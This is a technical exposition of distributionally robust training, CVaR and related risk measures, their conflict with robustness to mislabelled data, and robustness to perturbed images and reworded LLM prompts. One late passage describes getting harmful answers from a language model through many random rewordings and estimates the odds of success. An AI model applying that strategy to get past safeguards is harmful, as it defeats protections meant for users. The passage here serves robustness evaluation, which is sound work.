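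Ordinary training already finds the right classifier for a divergence ball, but guaranteeing a low robust error can take more data. With a chi-squared ball of radius 0.5, an ordinary error rate of 1% becomes a robust error rate of about 11%, and getting the robust rate down to 1% requires an ordinary rate of about 0.01%. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) work out how many examples this takes in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*. If some available classifier makes no mistakes, the number needed to bring the error below $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon$ for ordinary error and like $1/\varepsilon^2$ for robust error under a chi-squared ball. If no perfect classifier is available, both grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

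The second theorem, from *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022), covers any training method that gives weights to examples, including CVaR and Group DRO, even if the weights change during training. Suppose a linear model has more parameters than training examples, the examples' input vectors are linearly independent, and the loss is the squared error. Each training step then adds some combination of the input vectors to the parameters, and exactly one of the parameter settings that such steps can reach from a given starting point fits every example perfectly. Any method that drives the training error to zero therefore ends with the same model as ordinary training from the same starting point, whatever weights it uses.

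Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, if the learning rate is small and each example's weight converges to a positive value. They also prove a version for classification. *Contextures* (2025) repeats the conclusion that reweighting cannot improve on ordinary training under such conditions.

The gains in the *Just Train Twice* table are consistent with this, because those models were not trained until they fitted all the training data. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues found that they had to stop training early or use strong regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. Zhai and colleagues show that the regularisation must be strong enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse.

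A developer may need to address both problems. Grouping the cases restores a meaningful objective, but a large network that fits every example can still reach the ordinary solution. Regularisation prevents that but does not change how a divergence ball ranks classifiers by their mistakes. Wasserstein balls avoid the ranking problem because they move cases instead of reweighting them, so a correct answer close to the decision boundary counts against a classifier. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof that, for linear classifiers, Wasserstein DRO amounts to minimising a regularised ramp loss, which rises gradually near the boundary and then levels off.

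### Which distributions belong in the set?

Critics often object that DRO protects against changes that could never happen. For model C, the worst distribution in CVaR's set makes the cases with a loss of 10 ten times as frequent. Those cases may have nothing in common except that the model handles them badly, and no new hospital or season would make exactly those cases more common. Some of them may have wrong labels, which the next section discusses. Hu and colleagues attribute their negative results to letting each example's weight change independently of all the others.

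Using known groups limits how the data can be reweighted, but someone has to know which groups matter. *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023) describes an alternative by Setlur and colleagues, bit-rate constrained DRO, which allows only reweightings that follow a simple rule. This makes the set of reweightings less pessimistic, but it gives no guarantee against more complicated changes.

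A set can also be too small. CVaR's set surrounds the distribution that the developer has estimated, and if the estimate is poor, the true distribution may lie outside. Löhr and colleagues therefore learn a separate set for each input from the data. They call it a credal set, a term for a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the evidence. Let $\hat p$ be the estimated probabilities of the possible outcomes for an input $x$, based on similar training examples. The credal set comes from

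$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p) \le \frac{\ln(1/a)}{e(x)}.$$

Here $e(x)$ is the amount of nearby evidence, calculated by summing each training example's similarity to $x$ in the network's internal representation. The cut-off $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how well a distribution $p$ must explain that evidence, compared with $\hat p$, to be in the set. The set gets smaller as the number of similar examples grows.

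Suppose a car has crossed a stretch of road $k$ times without a crash. The estimated crash probability is 0, but a true crash probability of $p$ would also produce this record with probability $(1-p)^k$. If we treat $p$ as plausible when $(1-p)^k$ is at least a cut-off $a = 0.05$, crash probabilities up to 45% remain plausible after 5 crossings, and up to about 6% after 50. These plausible probabilities form the credal set, and the prediction minimises the worst expected excess over the CVaR threshold within it. The CVaR level $\alpha$ controls how cautious the prediction is about known risks, and $a$ controls how cautious it is about risks that the data don't rule out.

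Löhr and colleagues tested this in a simulated driving task with a short route through three hazardous cells and a longer, safe detour. The short route has the better expected reward but ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. An agent that maximised expected reward always took the short route. An agent that minimised CVaR using estimated probabilities also took it when the data contained few visits to the hazard, because the data included no crashes. The agent with credal sets never crashed. On images of tissue samples corrupted at five severities, the credal method's CVaR at levels 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99 was as low as or lower than that of the other methods. Its average performance was slightly worse under mild corruption and somewhat better under severe corruption.

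The driving task favours this approach because the cells with few observations were dangerous. An agent that treats missing data as a possible threat would also avoid a safe shortcut that nobody had explored. The credal sets also depend on the network's internal representation. If the network places a new kind of scan close to familiar ones, $e(x)$ will be large and the credal set small. Löhr and colleagues leave open whether the sets can carry a formal guarantee.

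## Why does guarding against bad outcomes conflict with resisting bad data?

The word "robust" has two meanings that lead to opposite advice. In DRO, a robust model still works when the data change after training, so training gives extra weight to large losses. In robust statistics, a robust estimate barely moves when some of the data are wrong, so the statistician gives extreme values little or no weight. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes robust statistics as dealing with errors that enter the data before anyone uses them to make a decision.

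Suppose a team tests two models on the same records. Model E has a loss of 0 on 99% of records and 1,000 on the other 1%, which have wrong labels. Model F always has a loss of 5. CVaR at 0.9 is 100 for E and 5 for F, so F looks far safer, although E makes no mistakes on correctly labelled records. F also has the lower expected loss, at 5 against 10, but expected loss is less sensitive to the wrong labels. If only 0.1% of the labels were wrong, E would have the lower expected loss, at 1 against 5, while F would still have the lower CVaR, at 5 against 10. The two measures would then rank the models differently because CVaR at 0.9 multiplies the effect of a rare labelling error by ten, just as it does for a rare true failure.

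VaR at 0.9 is 0 for E, so it picks the right model here. It would also pick E if every label were correct and E really did fail disastrously in one case out of a hundred.

The usual description of such errors is Peter Huber's contamination model, in which the training data come from

$$P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon\,\tilde P.$$

Here $P$ is the true distribution, $\varepsilon$ is the share of bad records (0.01 in the example), and $\tilde P$ can be any distribution.

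### Hampel's test and subadditivity

The statistician Frank Hampel gave the standard definition of resistance to bad data. An estimate is qualitatively robust if, for all large samples, we can keep the change in its distribution as small as we like by keeping the change in the data's distribution small enough. A change in the data counts as small if it moves every value slightly or moves a small share of the values any distance, such as replacing 1% of the losses with a billion.

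Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, showed that a weighted average of the quantiles of the loss can't meet this requirement and also be subadditive. If such a measure gives weight to ranks arbitrarily close to the top, a tiny share of bad records can push it to any value, provided their losses are large enough. A robust measure must therefore give no weight to ranks above some point. But in a subadditive measure the weights never decrease with rank, so a weight of zero at the top means zero everywhere, which is impossible because the weights integrate to one. Even the expected loss fails Hampel's test. VaR passes unless the loss distribution has a gap at the chosen quantile, but it isn't subadditive.

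They illustrate the clash with 1,000 simulated losses on a portfolio of derivatives. VaR and CVaR at 0.99 were close, at \$8.887 million and \$9.291 million. On these figures, one extra loss of \$20 million would raise CVaR by about 12%, and one of \$200 million would roughly triple it. VaR would move up by at most one place in the ordered list of losses, however large the extra loss was.

Estimating CVaR from a normal curve fitted to the losses makes a single outlier even more influential, because the calculation squares each loss.

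*Loss-Based Risk Measures* (2011) finds the same conflict between robustness and convexity, and suggests that the choice between them should depend on how the measure is used. A clearing house that sets daily margin requirements needs stable numbers, because an erratic measure could force traders to find large sums on a day when nothing happened in the market. Convexity may matter more to someone who uses the measure to allocate money between investments.

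### Degrees of robustness

Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, object to Hampel's test itself. Two distributions can be close in Hampel's sense and have completely different tails, so a measure can pass only by being almost insensitive to the tail, which is what a risk measure is supposed to assess. The test also classes both the expected loss and the worst-case loss as "not robust", although a bad record affects them very differently.

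Their remedy is to count a change as small only if it also barely changes the average of $|L|^p$ for some power $p$. With $p = 1$, giving 1% of records a loss of 1,000 is not a small change, because it moves the average by 10. Higher powers rule out more changes to the tail, so stability is easier to achieve. The index of qualitative robustness is $1/p$ for the smallest $p$ at which the measure is stable. For convex measures that depend only on the loss distribution, this $p$ is also the smallest $p \ge 1$ for which the measure is finite whenever the average of $|L|^p$ is finite.

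| Measure | Index |
| --- | --- |
| VaR | infinite (passes Hampel's test) |
| Expected loss | 1 |
| CVaR at any level below 1 | 1 |
| Mean plus one-sided standard deviation | 1/2 |
| Entropic risk, worst case | 0 |

Spectral measures with bounded weights, such as $2u$, also have an index of 1. The index can be lower if the weights grow without bound towards the worst case.

Moving from VaR to CVaR gives up some robustness, but not all. But the index is too coarse for choosing a CVaR level. The index is 1 at both 0.9 and 0.999, even though CVaR multiplies the effect of a rare error by ten at 0.9 and by up to a thousand at 0.999.

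### When the measure is the training target

So far, the model has been fixed and only the data has changed. In *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018) first choose the decision that minimises the risk measure on the available data. They then hold that decision fixed and require its risk to change little if the true distribution differs slightly from the data. In many simple problems, VaR generally fails this test and CVaR generally passes it.

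An optimiser exploits whatever the measure ignores. Suppose a model has a loss of 1,000 on exactly 10% of the training cases and 0 on the rest. Its VaR at 0.9 is 0, so no model with non-negative losses can have a lower VaR. But if the true share of failures is 10.1%, its VaR is 1,000. A developer who minimises CVaR would never choose this model over F, because its CVaR is already 1,000 when 10% of cases fail. In finance, *Trade-Off Between Robust Risk Measurement and Market Principals* (2011) reports that robust risk measures always produce pathological positions, called "Good Deals".

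This is a reason not to replace CVaR with VaR in training, but CVaR remains unsafe on data with wrong labels because it would still rank F above E.

### Discarding the worst points before weighting the tail

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tried to combine the two kinds of robustness in *DORO*. They began with COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend within two years. On the 5,049 training records, two forms of DRO, CVaR and a chi-squared ball, gave lower and much less stable accuracy than ordinary training. The team then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 records it fitted worst, and repeated this four more times. On the remaining 4,049 records, DRO became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO got worse again, while ordinary training barely changed.

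The flipped labels are the stronger evidence because those labels are known to be wrong. The thousand removed records probably included many correct records of people who behaved unexpectedly, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can remove good data.

Their method, DORO, builds the removal into each training step. It drops the fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch with the largest losses, then takes an ordinary DRO step on the rest. In a batch of 256 with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a CVaR level of 0.9, DORO drops the two worst examples and trains on roughly the next 25. On the earlier records, it gives E a risk of 0 and F a risk of 5. DORO gives the largest losses zero weight, so it is not subadditive, as Cont and colleagues' result requires.

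The table shows accuracy on the worst group. There are 16 groups on each of the two larger datasets.

| Training | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-squared | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

DORO improved every DRO result in the table, but only the gain for CVaR on CelebA is large, and on CivilComments the confidence intervals overlap. Average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.2% for chi-squared training on CelebA, although Zhai and colleagues write that it improved on every dataset. Training became steadier with DORO. For CVaR on CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across passes through the data fell from 11.5 points to 4.0, compared with 0.7 for ordinary training.

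*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends the idea to models that predict how long patients will survive. A common training loss for these models compares each patient who dies with all the others still alive at that time, so patients don't have separate losses that can be sorted. The method instead adjusts two sets of weights, one to reduce the influence of suspected errors and one to emphasise the hardest remaining cases. When the loss is a sum over examples, the method reduces to DORO with CVaR.

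The scores here measure how often a model puts two patients in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. In a simulation with 90% of the training data from one group, 8% from another and 2% outliers, a standard model scored about 0.55 on the worse-served group, and the new method scored about 0.70. Without trimming, the new method's scores fluctuated wildly. On METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset, with false survival times added, linear models scored 0.50 with standard training, 0.57 with DRO and 0.61 with the new method. On a second dataset, FLC, the new method raised the score only from 0.618 with standard training to 0.631, and it increased the error of the predicted survival probabilities from 0.100 to 0.119.

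### Why the losses cannot settle the question

In all these tests with planted errors, the experimenters knew which records were false, but a developer usually doesn't. Two situations could produce the records for model E. In the first, E's true loss is always 0, and the 1% of records with a loss of 1,000 are errors. In the second, those records are correct, and E fails on 1% of cases. The data are identical, so any method must give the same estimate in both situations. The true CVaR at 0.9 is 0 in the first and 100 in the second, so the estimate is wrong by at least 50 in one of them.

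An assumption about the true losses can narrow the gap. Suppose their root mean square is at most $\sigma$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of true cases has a loss of $M$, then $\varepsilon M^2 \le \sigma^2$, so $M$ is at most $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. These cases then add at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon M}{1-\alpha} \le \frac{\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{1-\alpha}$$

to CVaR. Zhai and colleagues prove that the best model under DORO's objective has a true CVaR within an amount of order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, and that no method can do better in general. With $\sigma = 100$, the expression above is 100, which is the whole amount in dispute for model E. With $\sigma = 20$, true losses on 1% of cases could be at most 200, so losses of 1,000 on that many cases could not all be real. But the developer has to know $\sigma$ from somewhere other than the contaminated data, and for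 a safety test the size of rare losses is usually the very thing in question.

The share $\varepsilon$ is another assumption. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest at $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and then fell, and Zhai and colleagues suggest that about 0.5% of the data are bad. But the smallest group makes up only about 0.8% of the data, so the drop could also mean that trimming had started to remove its members. Choosing the settings also required group labels in the validation data, as in the *Just Train Twice* tests.

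Trimming has the same weakness as VaR when the model can adapt to it. *Risk-Averse Optimization under Distributional Uncertainty with Rockafellian Relaxation* (Antil, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) calls outliers "endogenous" if their loss becomes extreme only under certain decisions. DORO discards the cases with the highest loss under the current model. If a medical model performs very badly on 0.5% of patients and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, those patients' losses may never enter the objective.

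Antil and colleagues combine CVaR with an optimistic step that chooses the decision and favourable changes to the data model together. In engineering simulations with corrupted samples, this method could recover the best decision for the clean data. As with the survival models, that decision was available for comparison.

The most direct way to tell the two cases apart is to collect more information about the suspicious records. In a dataset of 10,000 records, the worst 1% is only 100, few enough for a person to check the labels by hand.

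### Errors in the inputs

Some bad records stand out by their unusual inputs, whatever loss they produce. A Wasserstein ball handles these badly. If 1% of inputs lie 1,000 units from where they should be, moving them back shifts the data by 10 units on average, so the ball needs a radius of at least 10 to contain the true distribution. A ball that large also lets every correct input move by 10 units. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) gives this as a reason for changing the distance used to define the ball.

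Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, ignore the share $\varepsilon$ of the data that is most expensive to move and measure the distance for the rest. They also assume a limit on how widely the true data spread, since otherwise a distant point could be genuine. If the variance is at most 1 in every direction and the best model's loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the expected loss of the chosen model exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

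$$K\big(r + \sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}\big),$$

where $r$ is the radius and $d$ is the number of input dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions and 1% bad data, the second term is already 10. If the loss depends on only a few combinations of the inputs, the number of combinations can replace $d$.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that this approach can protect the wrong records. The set of distributions it guards against includes those obtained by deleting a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data, and the worst case deletes the easiest examples and keeps the outliers. As the radius shrinks to zero, the method becomes a variant of CVaR, which they call "the opposite of robust estimation". However, their formulation omits Nietert and colleagues' limit on the spread. A tight limit would exclude distributions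 that keep the most distant points, so the strength of the objection depends on how tight a limit the developer can assume.

Li and colleagues treat the two problems separately. They assume an adversary can inspect the training sample and replace a share $\varepsilon$ of it, and they require good performance on any distribution within a Wasserstein ball around the clean one. For linear models with a convex loss of limited slope, the worst case over that ball equals the ordinary expected loss plus a penalty on the size of the model's parameters. The penalty doesn't depend on the data, so corrupted data can affect training only through the averages it uses. The method replaces one of these averages with a robust estimate.

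This works because a small share of points can shift an average far only by increasing the spread in that direction, which makes them detectable. A wrong label does limited damage because the slope of the loss is bounded. If the spread of the true inputs is also bounded, the resulting error is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and doesn't grow with the dimension.

Li and colleagues criticise DORO because its guarantee holds only for the exact minimiser of its objective, which training may not find. Their own guarantee protects against small changes to the inputs, so training does not need to put extra weight on the cases with the largest losses. This largely avoids the conflict over rare losses, but a developer who wants a low CVaR on rare true failures needs a different guarantee.

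### Contamination after training

Bad or unfamiliar cases can also appear for the first time when the model is in use. If a share $\varepsilon$ of future cases could be anything at all, the worst expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[L] + \varepsilon \sup L,$$

which is infinite for every model if losses have no upper limit. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, make it finite by restricting both terms to a "bulk" region that contains most of the true distribution. They use one part of the training data to score how far a case lies from the centre, and the other part to choose a cut-off on that score. To allow for sampling error, they add a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$ to the share the region must contain, where $m$ is the number of cases in the second part and $1-\delta$ is the confidence. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence,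 the margin is 0.043, so they can certify a region containing at most 95.7% of cases. To bound the losses outside it, they need an assumption about how heavy the tail is.

House-price models trained on the eastern half of California were tested on the westernmost fifth. The new method had an average error of \$107,000, compared with \$123,000 for Wasserstein DRO, \$127,000 for ordinary training and \$130,000 for CVaR. Over the worst 2% of predictions, its average error was \$239,000, compared with \$272,000 for CVaR. On CivilComments, with simple word features and known groups, the method reached 51.6% worst-group accuracy and 82.8% average accuracy, compared with 45.6% and 77.0% for Group DRO. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 45.3% when trained on the same filtered data, so the improvement did not come from removing unusual comments.

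Chen and colleagues assume that the training data are clean and note that no one can infer the future $\varepsilon$ from them. Their method does not correct wrong labels. In the CivilComments test, the bulk region does not depend on labels, so a mislabelled comment with ordinary wording stays inside it and can determine the largest loss. If model E's bad records had ordinary inputs, its risk at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would be 19.9, almost twice its expected loss on the same records, while F's would still be 5.

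## How is robustness to altered inputs written as a risk measure?

A single input can change even if the mix of cases stays the same. For example, a camera might add noise to an image, someone might put a sticker on a road sign, or a user might word a question differently. The model's answer should stay the same if the right answer does.

An input $x$ with correct answer $y$ is altered by a random change $\delta$, drawn from a probability distribution over a set $\Delta$ of allowed changes. The loss $L_x = \ell(h(x+\delta), y)$ is therefore random, so any risk measure can summarise it. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) compares three such measures. The last column gives each measure's value when 0.5% of changes cause a mistake, with a loss of 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

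| Kind of robustness | Risk for one input | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average-case | $\mathbb{E}[L_x]$ | 0.005 |
| Probabilistic, with $\rho = 0.01$ | $\mathrm{VaR}_{1-\rho}(L_x)$ | 0 |
| Worst-case | highest loss over $\Delta$ | 1 |

The tolerance $\rho$ is the share of changes to an input on which the model may fail. The model's overall risk is the average of the risks at each input.

The worst-case risk defined above finds the worst change for each input before averaging over inputs, and this order matters. Suppose there are 100 images and 100 possible changes, and the model fails on each image under exactly one change, a different one for each image. Every change causes an error rate of only 1% across the images, so even the worst change looks harmless. But every image has a change that makes the model fail, so the worst-case risk is 100%.

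### Training on the worst share of changes

VaR is as hard to train on here as it was for rare large losses, so Robey and colleagues replace it with CVaR at level $1-\rho$. *It begins with a boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) shows that for a loss of 0 or 1, this CVaR is the share of changes that cause a mistake divided by $\rho$, capped at 1. In the example above, it is 0.5. The training algorithm is the earlier one for CVaR, except that each input has its own threshold. Before each parameter update, the algorithm draws several random changes to every input in the batch and adjusts that input's threshold to the resulting losses, repeating this a few times.

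Robey and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and let each pixel value change by up to 8/255 of its range. For comparison, they used adversarial training, which trains the model on the most harmful changes it can find. The version below finds these changes by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

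| Training | Unchanged images | Random changes | PGD attack | Images right under at least 99% of random changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 84.2% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| CVaR over changes | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

CVaR training lowered accuracy on unchanged images by about half a point and gave no protection against the attack. Its result in the last column was nearly six points above the best of nine competing methods.

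Robey and colleagues also reported that lowering $\rho$ raises accuracy under attack but reduces accuracy on unchanged images. Bungert and colleagues saw the same pattern when they reran the method on handwritten digits, but not on CIFAR-10. There, lowering $\rho$ from 0.5 to 0.01 cut accuracy on unchanged images from 90.7% to 81.7% and accuracy under attack from 2.0% to 0.2%. The share of images classified correctly under 99% of random changes also fell, from 81.6% to 70.0%, although lowering $\rho$ is meant to raise it. A likely reason is that very few of the sampled changes belong to the worst 1%, so each training step depends on very little data.

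### What later work corrected

Bungert and colleagues examined the shape of the decision boundary and found a flaw in the original objective. If a model misclassifies an image but classifies nearly all altered versions of it correctly, the VaR over changes is zero, so the objective does not penalize the mistake on the unaltered image. Their new objective is the larger of the loss on the unaltered input and the CVaR over changes, which in theory rules out such cases. In practice, it gave about the same accuracy as the old one, and images of this kind still occurred about as often, which they attribute to estimating CVaR from a limited sample.

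*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 models and concluded that adversarial training usually beats CVaR training, even on random changes. Adversarial training with PGD was also faster, taking 30 seconds per epoch (one pass through the data) compared with 61 for CVaR. Robey and colleagues had presented their CVaR method as needing less computation.

The conclusion about accuracy depends partly on which test images are counted. Robey and colleagues counted all of them. Zhang and colleagues call this a possible inconsistency and count only images that the model classifies correctly before any change. Their scores therefore don't penalize low accuracy on unchanged images, which is the main drawback of adversarial training. Multiplying each model's score by its accuracy on unchanged images restores the penalty, and the table shows the resulting scores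 for their CIFAR-10 models.

| Training | Right under 99% of small changes, among images first right | Same, among all images | Average accuracy under noise about three times as large, among all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 85.2% | 58.5% |
| Random noise | 94.9% | 89.4% | 77.5% |
| CVaR over changes | 92.6% | 83.2% | 70.7% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 98.0% | 82.2% | 81.0% |

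For small changes, adversarial training drops from first place to last when all images are counted. Under larger noise, it stays first whether or not all images are counted. CVaR training does worse in every column than adding one random change to each training image, so the case for it is weak on these figures.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) adapts adversarial training to random changes by giving less weight to the most harmful examples. An example with loss $\ell$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-\beta\ell}$, which is the weighting of tilted risk with the sign reversed. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under strong random noise rose from 77.0% with PGD training to 80.6%, but accuracy under PGD attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%. The weights probably matter less than the paper suggests. At its example value of $\beta = 0.001$, a loss that is 5 higher lowers the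 weight by only 0.5%. Without any weights the method still reached 79.8% under random noise, so most of the gain came from how it generates attacks, which includes adding random noise at each step.

### Choosing which changes to test

All these results assume a particular kind of noise, but a camera on a car also has to cope with fog, rain and shadows. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, start from the place where the model will work. The tester lists scenarios, estimates how likely each one is, and chooses a loss that reflects the damage from a mistake. Missing a pedestrian on the road, for example, should cost more than missing one on the pavement. The average loss in scenario $i$ is a "key risk indicator" $\hat\rho_i$, and the total risk is

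$$\hat\rho = \sum_i a_i\,\hat\rho_i, \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1,$$

where $a_i$ is the weight of the scenario. The method stores the loss for every image and every change, so the tester can alter the weights or add a scenario without running the old tests again.

Schwerdtner and colleagues compared 20 image classifiers under sensor faults, random noise, weather and attacks. Replacing the usual training loss with guided complement entropy made the classifiers much more resistant to attacks but hardly changed their resistance to anything else. Adding noise and other standard alterations to the training images helped about equally against random noise and attacks. A developer who tested the new loss only against attacks might have mistaken it for a general improvement.

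The total hides such differences because it is an expected loss over scenarios. Suppose attacks make up 0.1% of cases. A model that errs on 2% of ordinary images and every attacked image has a total risk of about 2.1%, which looks better than the roughly 3.0% of a model that errs on 3% of ordinary images and 10% of attacked ones. That ranking is correct only if attacks stay at 0.1%, and attackers who learn that they always succeed are likely to attack more often. Reporting the separate indicators, or the CVaR over scenarios, would show the first model's weakness to attacks.

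### Rewording a prompt

For a language model, the altered input can be a rewording with the same meaning. Rewordings have no obvious probability distribution, so a robustness score depends on how the tester produces them, and published results differ widely.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that paraphrasing multiple-choice questions lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 percentage points. In *EconEvals* (2025), which tests economic decisions, changing the people's names across 36 versions of a prompt made almost no difference. The choice among six models explained 97.9% of the variance in scores, and the choice of prompt explained 0.3%. *Brittlebench* (2026) suggests that the kind of change accounts for much of this disagreement. In its tests, paraphrasing did comparatively little harm, but changing individual words or adding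 context lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as those of open-weight models.

A small average effect can also hide failures on particular questions. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 reworded dilemmas, after two other models had checked that each rewording kept the meaning. But each dilemma had only one rewording, so the test could not identify a question that a model gets wrong under one wording in ten.

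*Hallucination-R1* (2026) looks for such questions by writing five paraphrases of each question that a model first answers correctly, and counting a failure if the model answers any of them incorrectly. Stronger models made fewer errors on a single paraphrase but still failed noticeably often on the worst of five. This failure rate rises with the number of paraphrases. If each one independently had a 5% chance of failure, the worst-of-five failure rate would be 23%, and the worst-of-ten rate would be 40%. A quantile or a CVaR instead stabilizes as the number of paraphrases grows.

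Another common measure is the difference in score between the best and worst prompt templates. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that this gap averaged 0.287 for small models and 0.217 for large ones when answers were scored by overlap with a reference answer, although in the Qwen family the larger model had the wider gap. Because this measure averages over tasks before comparing templates, a model could fail on different questions under different templates and still show no gap, as in the example of the 100 images above.

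Of these studies, *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) comes closest to a VaR over prompts. It estimates the quantiles of a model's performance over many templates without running every template on every question. About 200 evaluations, often less than a hundredth of the full number, were enough to estimate the median accurately. The extreme quantiles, which are the ones that matter for limiting bad outcomes, usually needed more evaluations.

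Two studies look for ways to make results steadier. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) tested 12,000 instructions in 11 styles each and found that prompts with higher average scores also had less variation in their scores. This may be partly because a score close to its maximum has little room to vary. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) changes the model instead. Its method finds the small shift in the model's internal representation of a prompt that does the most harm, then trains the model to answer well despite it. This improved average performance over paraphrases without requiring any for training.

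### When someone searches for the failures

A low failure share under random changes is weak evidence that a model will withstand an attack. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested one CIFAR-10 network on images it had first classified correctly. The network was right 99.3% of the time under random changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, but only 6.3% of the time under a PGD attack with the same limit.

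A simple linear classifier shows where such a gap can come from. Suppose it adds up the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image using weights of equal size but possibly different signs. An attacker can move every pixel in the harmful direction, so the effects add up, whereas those of random changes mostly cancel out. If each pixel can move by up to $\varepsilon$, the attacker can shift the total by $\sqrt{3 \times 3072} = 96$ times the standard deviation of the random shift. For an image five of these standard deviations from the decision boundary, fewer than one random change in three million causes a mistake, but an attacker can cause one by moving each pixel about 5% of the allowed amount.

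The same cancellation helps explain a theorem that Robey and colleagues use to support probabilistic robustness. For two classes with normally distributed inputs in $d$ dimensions, the gap between the best probabilistic risk and the lowest possible ordinary error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ for any fixed $\rho$ above zero, while the gap for worst-case robustness need not shrink. So probabilistic robustness adds little error in high dimensions, largely because random changes do little harm there.

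Wang and colleagues propose a measure between the two extremes, the lowest accuracy over a set of possible noise distributions. This applies DRO to the changes instead of the data. If the set includes distributions that always pick the most harmful change for each image, the measure equals worst-case robustness. For the network above, their estimates ranged from 86.5% to 95.0%, depending on what information about the image the noise could use. They describe these estimates as conservative, but a search that misses the worst distribution gives too high a figure. They prove that letting the noise depend on the image cannot raise the true value, yet doing so raised their estimate from 91.1% to 95.0%.

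An attacker may be able to get a harmful answer from a language model just by rewording the prompt at random. If one rewording in a thousand produces a harmful answer, a thousand independent random attempts have a 63% chance of finding at least one. Robustness to one kind of attack is also weak evidence of robustness to others. The CVaR-trained model in *PRBench* classified 41.8% of images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack, but none under AutoAttack, a standard suite of stronger attacks.

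## Does weighting losses as people do make a model better?

With CVaR, spectral measures and entropic risk, the developer chooses the level or weights. Liu and colleagues instead took their weights from experiments on how people choose between gambles. They reasoned that the wish for models that are fair as well as accurate is itself a human attitude, so a measure that copies human attitudes to risk might satisfy several such wishes at once.

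### Cumulative prospect theory

The weights come from cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 to describe how people choose between uncertain sums of money. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, such as their current wealth. They mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and they act as if rare extreme outcomes were more likely than they are.

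A value function describes the attitude to gains and losses. For an outcome $z$ and a reference point $z_0$,

$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z-z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0, \\ -2.25\,(z_0-z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0. \end{cases}$$

The constants are the median estimates from the 1992 experiments, as *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports them. With these values, losing \$100 matters as much as gaining about \$250.

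A weighting function describes the distortion of probabilities. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) gives the 1992 curve for losses as

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{0.69}}{\big(p^{0.69} + (1-p)^{0.69}\big)^{1/0.69}},$$

with 0.61 in place of 0.69 for gains. Here $p$ is the probability of doing at least as badly as some outcome, and the weight of that outcome is the difference between two values of $w$. For example, model C has losses of 10, 1 and 0 with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. The loss of 10 gets a weight of $w(0.05) = 0.11$, more than twice its probability. The loss of 1 gets $w(0.20) - w(0.05) = 0.15$, about the same as its probability.

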